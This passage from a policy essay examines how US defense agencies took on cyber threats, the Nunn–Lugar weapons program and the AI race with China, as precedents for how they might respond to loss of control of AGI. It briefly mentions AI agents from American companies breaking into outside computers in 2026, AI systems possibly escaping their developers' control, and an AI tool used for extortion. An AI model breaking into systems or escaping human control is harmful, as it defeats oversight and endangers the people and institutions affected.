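The Air Force was the first to respond, announcing its own cyber command on November 2, 2006. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the plans included a $1 billion budget and up to 500 jobs, and politicians from 18 states tried to attract the headquarters. In March 2008, the U.S. Air Force's *Officials detail scope, units of AFCYBER command* (2008) described a larger structure, with 541 headquarters positions and more than 65 squadrons. Most of the units already existed, and some flew aircraft that jammed enemy radar. The Air Force could claim a new mission largely by regrouping people it already had, the kind of expansion Friedman's theory predicts.

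The Air Force still abandoned its separate cyber command after problems with its nuclear weapons. In August 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the service's two top leaders in 2008 over its handling of nuclear weapons and parts, and their successors focused more on nuclear controls. That October, they assigned the cyber work to a lower-level unit under Air Force Space Command instead.

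The plan had other weaknesses. John Pike, a defense analyst, said of the proposed command that "the more you studied it, the less you understood it". The law that defines the services' roles gave none of them responsibility for cyberspace, as an Air Force general acknowledged in Defense One's *Air Force demotes Cyberspace Command* (2008). The NSA was already responsible for offensive operations, and civilian agencies handled private infrastructure. eWeek's *Georgia Under Cyber Assault, but U.S. Air Force Considers Delaying Cyber Command* reported that the Army and Navy had similar programs. The Air Force wanted the mission and had a billion-dollar plan and support in Congress, but it could not take over the mission while other organizations had claims to it.

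### US Cyber Command

The organization that succeeded grew around the NSA. In 2004 Rumsfeld split the original task force's successor in two, giving defense to the head of the Pentagon's communications agency and attack to the director of the NSA. In June 2009 Gates ordered the two halves to merge as US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010 beside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. Its first commander, General Keith Alexander, was the NSA's director and had argued for the command's creation. He kept both jobs, as his successors have. Each of the first three commanders was promoted to four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, on appointment.

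The command began as part of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Alexander's successor, Admiral Michael Rogers, argued publicly for raising its status. Congress had reached the same view, and its defense authorization act for fiscal 2017 required the change. President Trump ordered it in August 2017, and on May 4, 2018, Cyber Command became a full combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces in operations.

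The table gives staff and budget figures at several dates. The 2008 figures come from OODA Loop and the Air Force, the 2012 figure for total spending comes from a speech by the defense secretary, and the Cyber Command figures through 2020 come from Warner. Later figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) and, for fiscal 2027, from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

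| Date | What the figure covers | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Air Force's planned cyber command | 541 at headquarters | $1 billion |
| Fiscal 2010 | The two units that became Cyber Command | just over 500 | not given |
| 2012 | Planned force of 133 cyber teams | 6,187 | not given |
| 2012 | All Pentagon cybersecurity | not given | over $3 billion |
| Fiscal 2020 | Cyber Command | 1,778, plus 5,094 in the teams | $596 million |
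| Fiscal 2026 | Cyber Command, including the teams | not given | $2.6 billion requested |
| Fiscal 2026 | All Pentagon cyber activities | not given | $15.1 billion requested |
| Fiscal 2027 | All Pentagon cyber activities | not given | nearly $20.5 billion requested |

The rows measure different things, so together they do not give a single growth rate. Some of the command's growth also came from money that others already controlled. Congress has given it authority over a share of the Pentagon budget that now comes to nearly $4 billion, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), the current commander's testimony to the Senate. Even so, an activity that no one was in charge of in 1997 had become a large and fast-growing part of the defense budget.

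The command's growth did not depend on success in battle. Ashton Carter, who had approved the 133 teams as deputy secretary, later said that he was "largely disappointed" in the command's work against the Islamic State. Some commanders praised that work, and Carter partly blamed intelligence agencies for delaying the use of cyber weapons because they wanted to protect their own sources.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

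On October 11, 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned business executives in New York that hostile states or extremists could use cyber attacks to derail passenger trains or trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country (*Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, 2012). He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He had used that phrase many times before, according to the U.S. Army's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012). He also compared the moment to the time before September 11, 2001, and said that attackers were already plotting.

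Critics had already objected to this kind of talk. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, a working paper from the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Brito and Watkins (2011) complained of "alarmist rhetoric" from Washington. One of their examples was Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who had compared the possible effects of cyberattacks with those of weapons of mass destruction. They argued that the public could not verify the evidence for such claims, and that the country might be repeating the threat inflation that preceded the Iraq war. They also feared that a "cyber-industrial complex" would stir up demand for the defenses it sold the government. A 2012 journal version added a comparison with the bomber gap of the 1950s.

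Panetta's speech a year and a half later gave their supporters more material. The Brookings commentary *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* called it "another helping of heated rhetoric" and noted that security websites had published the supposedly secret details months earlier.

Some specialists rejected the charge. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the subject important but the conclusions incorrect. The speech is also a mixed example of budget-seeking. Panetta defended spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity at the Pentagon at a time of fiscal restraint. But he devoted much of the speech to a bill that would set security standards for private companies and help them share information with the government. The bill would have brought little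 money to his department. He also said that the Department of Homeland Security led on domestic cybersecurity and that protecting private networks day to day was not the military's job.

### Which predictions came true

Panetta's claim that foreign intruders were getting into the computers that control electricity, water and transport has held up well. In 2015 Admiral Rogers told the Senate that intruders with Russian and Chinese backing had tried, sometimes successfully, to establish a lasting presence in American networks. Officials have testified regularly about such intrusions since then. In April 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told the House that China was placing disruptive tools inside critical American infrastructure for use in a possible conflict (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She named two state-sponsored hacking groups, Volt Typhoon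 and Salt Typhoon, and said they persisted even after discovery.

His predictions about what attackers would do with that access have been much less accurate. When Sutton and Rudd described the threat in April 2026, neither cited a derailed train, a poisoned water supply or a blackout across part of the United States. Both were asking Congress for support and had good reason to mention such an attack. They instead reported espionage, ransomware and theft, including more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole in 2025.

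Alexander came close to conceding the point in 2014. He told Congress that when he took over the NSA in 2005, many people thought of cyber operations as something like nuclear exchanges or commando raids. They did not foresee the slow campaigns that followed, in which intruders settle into a network and defenders spend weeks or months removing them.

The charge of threat inflation therefore fits the predicted catastrophes better than the intrusions. Panetta described the worst outcomes in detail but gave no probabilities. His comparison with the eve of September 11 suggested an urgency that the fourteen years since have not borne out. A defender of the warnings can reply that China is saving its access for a war that has not happened, or that American power has kept attackers from going further. Warner, whose employer benefits from the argument, thinks the command has probably had some deterrent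 effect. Both claims are hard to test. Inspectors could count missile launchers, but an attack that a rival has prepared and not carried out looks much the same whether the rival is deterred, patient or uninterested.

### What made a civilian technology a military problem

The intruders were often foreign, and they entered the Pentagon's own networks. Every military organization already accepts the job of protecting its forces from a foreign enemy, so the mission fit once officers had described networks as terrain or weapons. Fears that a rival state will get AGI first, or that hostile groups will misuse it, involve a comparable enemy. Loss of control need not involve one, and American companies had launched the AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026.

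The NSA was another advantage because it already had the staff, the technical skills and a related job. Companies knew their own networks best, but the NSA knew more about who was attacking them. A national plan published under President Clinton in 2000 described it as the only organization able to connect data on intrusions with intercepted foreign communications. An agency can thus have an information advantage about a threat even when it did not build the technology. For AGI, that advantage is likely to concern foreign laboratories, which would help an agency argue that its country is in a race to build AGI. The NSA already uses frontier AI models, but the companies that train them hold most of the evidence about whether such systems escape their developers' control.

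Cyber defense also gave the military plenty to buy. The fiscal 2026 request included $9.1 billion for cybersecurity, including encryption and the protection of weapons systems, and $5.4 billion for cyber operations. One small program's request was $62.5 million for sensors and portable kits that help teams hunt for intruders. AI is now in this budget as another useful tool. According to ExecutiveGov, Cyber Command requested $138 million for its main AI program in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million a year earlier, to help its staff sift data and respond to attacks faster. An agency worried about losing control of AI could pay for research and testing, but it could not order a finished defense, since researchers still disagree about what would work.

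Officials seem to have believed in the cyber threat. They held their most alarming exercise in secret, and they made the same case in private briefings as in public testimony. Political leaders did not ask them to play the threat down. President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure in May 1998, Obama supported raising Cyber Command's status, and Trump ordered it. Warning about cyber threats was therefore easier than warning about the missile gap, when Air Force generals had to contradict their own president.

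Civilian ownership limited what the Pentagon could take over. It gained a command responsible for its own networks and for operations against foreign hackers, but responsibility for private networks remained divided among Homeland Security, the FBI and the companies themselves. The 2012 bill that Panetta wanted was already stalled in Congress when he spoke. The alarm produced a military force more readily than rules for industry. This matters for AGI because loss of control would probably begin inside a private company, where civilians kept responsibility for cyber threats.

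### How long a new mission takes

Cyber Command began work 27 years after Reagan's question about *WarGames*, 15 years after defense leaders publicly admitted that their networks were vulnerable and 13 years after Eligible Receiver. It took another eight years to become a full combatant command. FCW's *The 20-year climb to an elevated CyberCom* (2017) counted 20 years from Eligible Receiver to Trump's order to elevate the command. The command's 133 teams took from late 2012 until mid-2018 to become fully operational.

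Once someone in authority had decided to create an organization, setting it up took very little of this time. The first task force followed the exercise by eighteen months, and Cyber Command opened within about a year of Gates's order. Current plans have a similar timeline. Two Washington research organizations estimated that a separate Cyber Force, a new military service, would need $10 billion and at least a year (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). A Senate committee rejected a proposal for such a service that same month (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*).

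In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, with a target date of October 1, 2027. He is seeking about $50 billion for the machines, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), but Congress has not approved it. The schedule suggests that a command built around equipment the services already want can open about a year after it is announced.

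The best-known warnings about AGI from the heads of AI companies date from 2023. The Pentagon created its first cyber task force about three years after its public admission of 1995, so it would not be unusual for AGI to go a few years without a defense organization responsible for it. But before creating the task force, the Pentagon had also failed an exercise on its own networks and suffered a real intrusion. Defense agencies have had no equally direct experience of losing control of an advanced AI system, and nobody knows how long they would take to respond without such an experience.

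## Unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons and the Nunn–Lugar program

The Nunn–Lugar program is an American effort, begun in 1991, to help the states of the former Soviet Union secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored the law behind it, and the Pentagon had to carry it out. The idea came from Congress and a university, whereas military officers had argued for a cyber command. The Pentagon did not request money for the program until its fiscal 1994 budget. Pentagon leaders knew about the danger, but reducing it meant spending defense money on a former enemy's safety.

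### A nuclear state breaks up

In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved into fifteen states. U.S. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney put the Soviet stockpile at 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons. Most were in Russia, but a secret CIA paper from September 1991, which Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, lists 3,429 strategic warheads, the kind meant for long-range missiles and bombers, in other republics.

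The former Soviet states also held enough material for many more bombs. According to *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, a late-1990s Arms Control Association article, about 1,200 tons of highly enriched uranium and nearly 200 tons of plutonium were stored at some 50 sites. Obtaining such material is the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, so a buyer of stolen uranium could skip most of the work.

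The Soviet Union had protected its weapons and materials largely by policing the whole society and isolating the people who handled them. When the police state disappeared, many sites had little other protection. In 1993 the minister of atomic energy told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at two nuclear weapons centers had not received their July salaries. In 1994 the American embassy in Moscow sent a cable about "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear facilities.

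Ashton Carter, a Harvard specialist who had worked for years on the control of American nuclear weapons, thought no custodial system could be completely safe in these conditions. In *Ashton Carter*, a Frontline interview from about 1999, he said both superpowers had designed their controls to stop a rogue officer or a small group, not "for a revolution".

Defense Secretary Cheney made a similar point on television on December 15, 1991, saying that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could still escape it. Blanton and Savranskaya call this a prediction, but Cheney was illustrating what a one percent failure would mean. Three days earlier, President George H. W. Bush had signed a law to address the danger. The Pentagon had spoken publicly about the threat but had not asked for a program to meet it.

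### How Congress assigned the job

Nunn visited Moscow shortly after the coup, spoke with Gorbachev and came home worried. According to his later account, in remarks on the Clinton White House website, an early proposal met "overwhelming opposition" in the House and the Senate. In early November, Carter presented a Carnegie-funded study of Soviet nuclear security. Nunn then joined forces with Lugar, who was very influential among Republicans, and they had a consensus within three or four weeks. Nunn was speaking to people interested in how science can promote global stability, and he may have given the study too much credit. Still, the analysis that he thought changed senators' minds came from a university and a private foundation.

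The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8. It authorized the Pentagon to spend $400 million to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, safeguard them until they were destroyed, and prevent their spread. Its opponents called the money foreign aid and wanted it spent on American forces. Some also argued that every dollar the United States spent guarding old Soviet weapons would free a dollar for new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Senator Joe Biden replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves".

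Congress also required the president to certify each year that a recipient was committed to six conditions, including paying a substantial share of the cost, limiting its military modernization to legitimate defense needs, and observing human rights.

### Why an unfunded task loses to existing programs

The $400 million was to come from funds the Pentagon already had for other purposes. A separate spending law allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to that amount but did not require it to, and Congress repeated the arrangement for fiscal 1993.

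A transfer of this kind funds a new task that has no account of its own by taking money from department managers who have already planned how to spend it. A manager who gives up money loses training, repairs or supplies, while one who delays loses nothing, because the permission to transfer eventually expires and the money stays where it was. The people asking for the money have no budget to bargain with, and the guards and engineers in Russia and Ukraine who would benefit most directly do not vote in any congressional district.

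In Niskanen's model, an agency promotes a threat to enlarge its total budget. Suppose a new task brings in *n* dollars of new money and takes *t* dollars from existing programs. The agency's total budget then grows by *n*, whatever the size of the danger. Under the 1991 law, *n* was zero and *t* could be as much as $400 million. A more frightening estimate of loose warheads would have helped the Pentagon's budget only if it had persuaded Congress to add money.

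The sum at stake was only about 0.3 percent of American military spending in a typical year. The Defense Department could easily have afforded it, but the loss would have fallen on a few accounts. The Pentagon first drew on its Defense Business Operations Fund, a revolving fund for internal purchases. Its comptroller's office said that this money was no longer available by 1993, and program officials then had difficulty finding other accounts to pay for $310 million in fiscal 1993 projects.

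### The first three years

The clearest evidence on the program's pace comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table combines figures from two GAO reports, *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993) and *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994). Money is obligated when the government legally commits it, usually by signing a contract, and disbursed when the government pays it out.

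| Date | Planned | Obligated | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | $304 million | $20 million | not given |
| April 1994 | $961 million | $117 million | $44 million |
| June 1994 | $969 million | $223 million | about $50 million |
| September 1995 (Pentagon forecast) | not given | almost $600 million | not given |

A year after the Nunn–Lugar law passed, the Pentagon had committed about 5 percent of the first $400 million, none of it to specific projects in Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. By the end of January 1993, it had delivered six sets of emergency equipment and 250 surplus Army armored blankets, which protect warheads in transit. The blankets began to arrive after Russia had finished withdrawing Soviet short-range nuclear warheads from the other republics. In June 1994, the Pentagon planned to spend $273 million in Ukraine but had paid out about $30,000.

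In September 1993 the authority to transfer $212 million of the first $400 million expired unused. Program officials blamed slow agreements and changing project requirements, and they asked Congress to restore it. Congress later extended the authority, but only as far as appropriations acts allowed. In March 1994, more than two years after the law passed, the program had $278 million available to spend, although Congress had permitted $800 million in transfers.

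### Other causes of delay

These figures show that the Pentagon moved slowly, but not that it was unwilling. Carter recalled resistance inside the department, where he said people still thought of the former Soviet states as the enemy and nobody had ever worked with them. He was an advocate of the program and was describing obstacles he had overcome, so he may have exaggerated them. The Congressional Research Service, which had less at stake, also noted "reticence" among some officials in the first Bush administration. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar at 15* reports that some American policymakers thought the program diverted precious Pentagon resources.

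Legal requirements and procurement problems caused some of the delay. Before spending anything in a recipient country, the United States had to negotiate an umbrella agreement on the legal status of its personnel and the customs rules for its aid. Pentagon lawyers warned Carter that if even a nickel reached the black market, he and his colleagues would be "testifying for the rest of your lives". The Pentagon therefore gave equipment and services instead of cash, and its procurement system, which had trouble buying aircraft in California, had to run projects in Ukraine. After having trouble adapting American railcars to Russian tracks, engineers also spent two years developing security kits for Russian railcars.

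The recipients were slow as well. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a center for unemployed weapons scientists by almost two years. Russia also refused to let Americans take part in dismantling its warheads. In March 1992 the head of its foreign intelligence service, Yevgeny Primakov, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian weapons in order to put them under U.S. control.

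Even an eager department would have faced these obstacles, and they probably explain most of the first year's delay. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, testimony from July 1992, reported that a shortage of money had not been a problem, even though the Pentagon had not yet tied most of the $400 million to projects. But the obstacles do not explain the trouble over the fiscal 1993 projects, because neither Ukrainian politicians nor Russian secrecy prevented the Pentagon from finding $310 million in its own accounts.

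Some critics sincerely doubted that the program would work. The Cato Institute argued, in a critique whose title called the program a "dangerous illusion", that it had done relatively little and had grown into a Pentagon bureaucracy. GAO gave these doubts some support. Russia was dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year on its own and was well ahead of schedule in eliminating the missiles and launchers covered by START I, a 1991 arms reduction treaty. But the auditors thought American aid appeared crucial in Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

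These doubts were about the remedy, and they grew as evidence of slow progress accumulated. They cannot explain how the Pentagon behaved before the program had a record to judge, when Cheney had already told a television audience that hundreds of weapons might go missing.

### A budget line and people to defend it

For fiscal 1994 Congress gave the program $400 million that could be spent only on this purpose. The program no longer had to take money from other offices, and an office that failed to use its money would have to explain why to Congress. It also gained a special coordinator in the Pentagon and a formal name, Cooperative Threat Reduction. Carter became an assistant secretary of defense. William Perry, secretary from 1994, called the program "defense by other means" and argued that it bought more security per dollar than any weapon.

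The amount obligated rose from $117 million in mid-April 1994 to $222 million at the end of May. The new budget line may not have been the only cause. At about the same time, agreements that officials had negotiated for two years were coming into force, and President Clinton's administration supported the program more strongly than its predecessor had. A commission led by Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, identified many of the later projects. But if foreign obstacles had been the only problem, Congress would have had less reason to stop relying on transfers.

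Once the program had its own budget, it also began to behave more like the agencies Friedman and Niskanen describe. GAO found in 1994 that officials had no long-term plan and had not estimated the total cost of their priorities. They intended to keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress had accepted that figure. They had also claimed that Russia could not meet its START I obligations without American help. GAO judged this claim overstated. Program officials conceded the point but said Russia would need help with the next treaty, START II.

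The Pentagon rejected part of this criticism, arguing that the Soviet breakup had left Russian equipment and skilled workers stranded in other countries and that American tools would speed up the work. Its argument was reasonable, but the program's defenders now had a reason to exaggerate how much others needed it, which the Pentagon had not had two years earlier.

### What the program achieved

According to the Arms Control Association, by April 1997 the program had helped move more than 3,300 strategic warheads to Russia from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the last of them by the end of 1996. With American help, the former Soviet states had also eliminated 150 missile silos, 128 launchers for submarine missiles and 35 strategic bombers, and had taken about 1,200 Russian strategic warheads off deployed systems. In November 1994, in Project Sapphire, American officials flew more than 600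 kilograms of poorly guarded highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. In a 2016 tally, the Lugar Center counted more than 7,600 warheads deactivated and 2,500 missiles destroyed over the life of the program.

It is uncertain how much of this would have happened without American aid. Russia had removed the short-range warheads largely by itself, and it wanted the other republics' strategic weapons too. A Russian technical adviser wrote in 1994 that Ukraine could not safely keep its warheads much longer because they were nearing the end of their 12-year service life. But American aid gave Ukraine equipment, technical help and a reason to cooperate. At Pervomaysk, Americans helped remove the warheads and then the missiles, and blew up the silos.

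No nuclear weapon is known to have reached a buyer or a terrorist. Carter, who as an official had checked the intelligence reports every morning for signs of a theft, said he had never expected to get from 1991 to 1999 without one. Thieves did take weapons-usable material in about half a dozen known cases, always in very small amounts. The absence of a disaster could mean that the program worked or that Cheney's hypothetical figure was too high, and the record does not contain enough evidence to tell which.

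### A threat that offered the Pentagon nothing

In 1991 no American organization was responsible for securing another country's unguarded weapons. The Pentagon got the task because Congress had chosen to fund it from the defense budget, while an interagency group led by the National Security Council set the priorities. Agencies took responsibility for the problem only later, and never completely. In the mid-1990s the Departments of Energy and State took over projects that relied on their expertise, such as protecting nuclear materials and finding civilian work for weapons scientists.

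Helping to guard Soviet nuclear weapons fit poorly with the mission of the American armed forces. The forces had spent four decades preparing to deter or destroy these weapons, so they knew them well, but paying to protect them seemed like the opposite of their job. The work was more familiar to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories handled nuclear material every day. In 2001 a task force sponsored by the department called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the "most urgent unmet national security threat".

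The Nunn–Lugar program bought cranes, plasma cutters, railcar kits, storage containers and incinerators for rocket fuel, and American companies such as Bechtel won some of the contracts. But this equipment went to foreign engineers, and an agency gains little from a purchase that leaves its own forces no larger or better equipped. The explanation that "nothing can be bought" to meet a threat therefore needs refining, because an agency's incentive depends on whether it would want to keep what it buys.

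American intelligence agencies knew a good deal about where the Soviet weapons were, and officials seem to have believed the danger was real. The agencies had secret information and an alarming threat, two of the main elements of the missile gap, but they did not lead the campaign for a remedy. Reasonable doubt about the threat explains little of this. Political direction may explain more, since some members of George H. W. Bush's administration were hesitant and the program moved faster under Clinton.

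Congress can overrule an unwilling department, but if a law assigns a task without money, much of the decision stays with the people who would lose by carrying it out. The Nunn–Lugar program had large majorities, a popular cause and two powerful senators, but it still took about two years to get its own appropriation and longer to get most of its money committed. Congress has since also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. Nunn and Lugar's law specified what the department could do with the money, whereas to address loss of control of AGI, Congress would first have to decide what it wanted the Pentagon to buy, and from whom.

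## The Pentagon and the AI race with China

Competing with China in artificial intelligence offers the Pentagon drones, software, data centers and a new command, whereas securing Soviet warheads offered it almost nothing it wanted to keep. Since 2017, American defense officials have used strategy papers, testimony and budget requests to make some version of the argument that the United States is in an AI race with China. So defense agencies have raised alarms about falling behind in AI, and the remedy they propose is usually to adopt it faster.

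### From Project Maven to the CDAO

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team called Project Maven. Its first task was to develop software to pick out objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, because analysts could not watch all of it. Work also argued more broadly that the Pentagon needed AI to stay ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. Three months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, a date that American officials still cite.

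The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI through the armed services. Its first director was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven. In late 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would merge the center with several data and software offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. According to *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (Demarest, 2022), the new office reached full operations on June 1, 2022, was responsible for overseeing and speeding up the use of AI, and reported directly to the deputy secretary. One of its first leaders was a chief of AI assurance, whose job was to check that systems behave as intended. The Pentagon therefore had an official responsible for one of the four dangers, the failure of its own AI.

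The CDAO's position was insecure despite its mandate. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would create "a powerful innovation engine", but senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving for months. The office also abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. The CDAO's chief, Douglas Matty, left after about eight months to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, according to *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2025). Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, took over in January 2026, and in November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office.

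In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office lost a directorate and its chief moved to a missile program, although Friedman would expect officials to protect and enlarge an office that exists to win a race. The office was responsible for military AI, but it was not strong, and most of the money went elsewhere.

### Two commissions

Much of the early alarm came from outside the Pentagon. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was led from 2019 to 2021 by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Work was its vice chairman, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it within a decade. A flattering profile in AI Today (2025) credits the commission with transforming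 how Washington understood AI.

The commissioners also devoted a chapter to making military AI reliable enough for its users to trust, and they asked the government to reaffirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. But several of them worked for companies that sell computing to the government, so they had an interest in what they recommended. Industry had more information about AI than the Pentagon did and more to gain from the response, whereas in the missile gap the Air Force had both the information and the interest.

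The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, went further in November 2024. The top recommendation of its 32 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a DX rating, the highest priority the government can assign to an order, and Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies.

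They offered little evidence for this proposal. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that they described the two countries as "neck and neck", with each ahead in some technologies. Their report was almost 800 pages long, yet it mentioned AGI only where it recommended a race, and critics noted that it contained no evidence of a Chinese program to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Of all the official or semi-official American warnings about China and AI, this one is the most like the missile gap, because it warned of a specific and frightening effort by a rival without showing that the effort existed.

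However, the commission could only make recommendations, and the new AI strategy that the Pentagon published about fourteen months later did not mention AGI.

### Hegseth's strategy memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed that strategy on January 9, 2026. In the memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He called the change a race and wrote that "speed wins". In a passage about the design of computer systems, he mentioned "the AI arms race" as an accepted fact.

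Hegseth's six-page memorandum does not name China. He referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and wrote that the United States should build on its lead over them. A classified annex may be more specific. In a speech about the strategy, he made the US position sound worse than he had in the memorandum, saying that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race" while the Pentagon ran a peacetime science fair, according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*. Listeners could easily have concluded that the United States was behind.

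Most of the memorandum concerns what the Pentagon should do. Hegseth started seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge tests ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons. Agent Network develops AI programs that act with some independence, for work ranging from campaign planning to the steps between finding a target and striking it. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the barriers.

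He tied funding to these orders. The CDAO would measure how much people used each AI system and how much it helped, and later funding would depend mainly on those measures. Officials would review the budget of any exercise that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Commanders who wanted to keep their exercises funded therefore had a reason to include AI, whatever their views on China.

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. If the defense secretary meant that, he had weighed a risk close to loss of control and decided to accept it. But officials also use the word for agreement among offices, and the sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site,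 paraphrased it as a warning that moving too slowly was riskier than "moving imperfectly". Hegseth did not define the term, and under either reading he gave no estimate of the risk, so the sentence is poor evidence that anyone at the Pentagon had assessed it.

### The intelligence agencies' version

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) was more restrained in its annual threat assessment of March 2026. It warned against assuming that every problem in the world threatens the United States. Its top concerns for the homeland were organized crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers and weapons of mass destruction. It gave AI about a page, in a new section on technology that also covered quantum computing.

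Still, AI was more prominent than before. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the agencies calling AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". The agencies noted that armed forces had used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts. They also wrote that AI's autonomy carried dangers that careful engineering should reduce before wide deployment, advice that fits badly with Hegseth's orders of two months earlier.

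Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate with a prepared statement that contains the clearest warning about human control of AI from any defense or intelligence leader in these documents. She said it would be critical that humans remain in control of AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She did not say which machines she meant, how likely the danger was or which agency should deal with it, and her next sentence was about China.

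Gabbard also said that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She did not name a country in her statement, but Defense One described the operation as run from China.

The assessment dealt mainly with threats in the coming year, which might explain why the agencies did not discuss AGI. But Gabbard looked nine years ahead on missiles, forecasting that the number able to reach the American homeland from foreign arsenals would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts have counted missiles since the 1950s and have routines for projecting how many a rival will build. They have no comparable routine for AI systems that might escape control, the sort of omission that Eden's theory of organizational frames would predict.

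The table shows how the documents of 2024 to 2026 treat the four dangers.

| Document | A rival gets or uses AI first | Misuse | Failure of the military's own AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China commission's AGI recommendation, November 2024 | The whole reason for the program | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hegseth's memorandum, January 2026 | Central, though no country appears by name | Absent | Testing treated as a possible obstacle | At most one ambiguous phrase |
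| Threat assessment and Gabbard's statement, March 2026 | China, with its 2030 goal | Cybercrime and extortion | A call for careful engineering | One sentence by Gabbard |

Political leaders clearly influenced the assessment. Gabbard told the senators that it followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. In 2024 the intelligence chiefs had talked at length about AI in election interference and disinformation. Defense One noted that the subject almost vanished in 2026, after the administration and Republicans in Congress had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, found that the assessment also did not mention the Chinese hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief warned the House about both groups a month later, so officials still considered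 them a threat.

These omissions show that intelligence agencies can leave out a danger they take seriously, but not that anyone told them to leave out loss of control. Gabbard's sentence suggests that the subject was not forbidden in March 2026.

### What the money buys

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon gave autonomy and AI their own budget line for the first time and requested $13.4 billion for it. The line covered aerial drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, uncrewed vessels on and under the sea, and the software that supports them. According to MeriTalk, $200 million of it, about 1.5 percent, was for "AI and automation". Another $150 million was for modernizing business systems, and the remaining $13.05 billion was for the uncrewed vehicles and vessels and their software.

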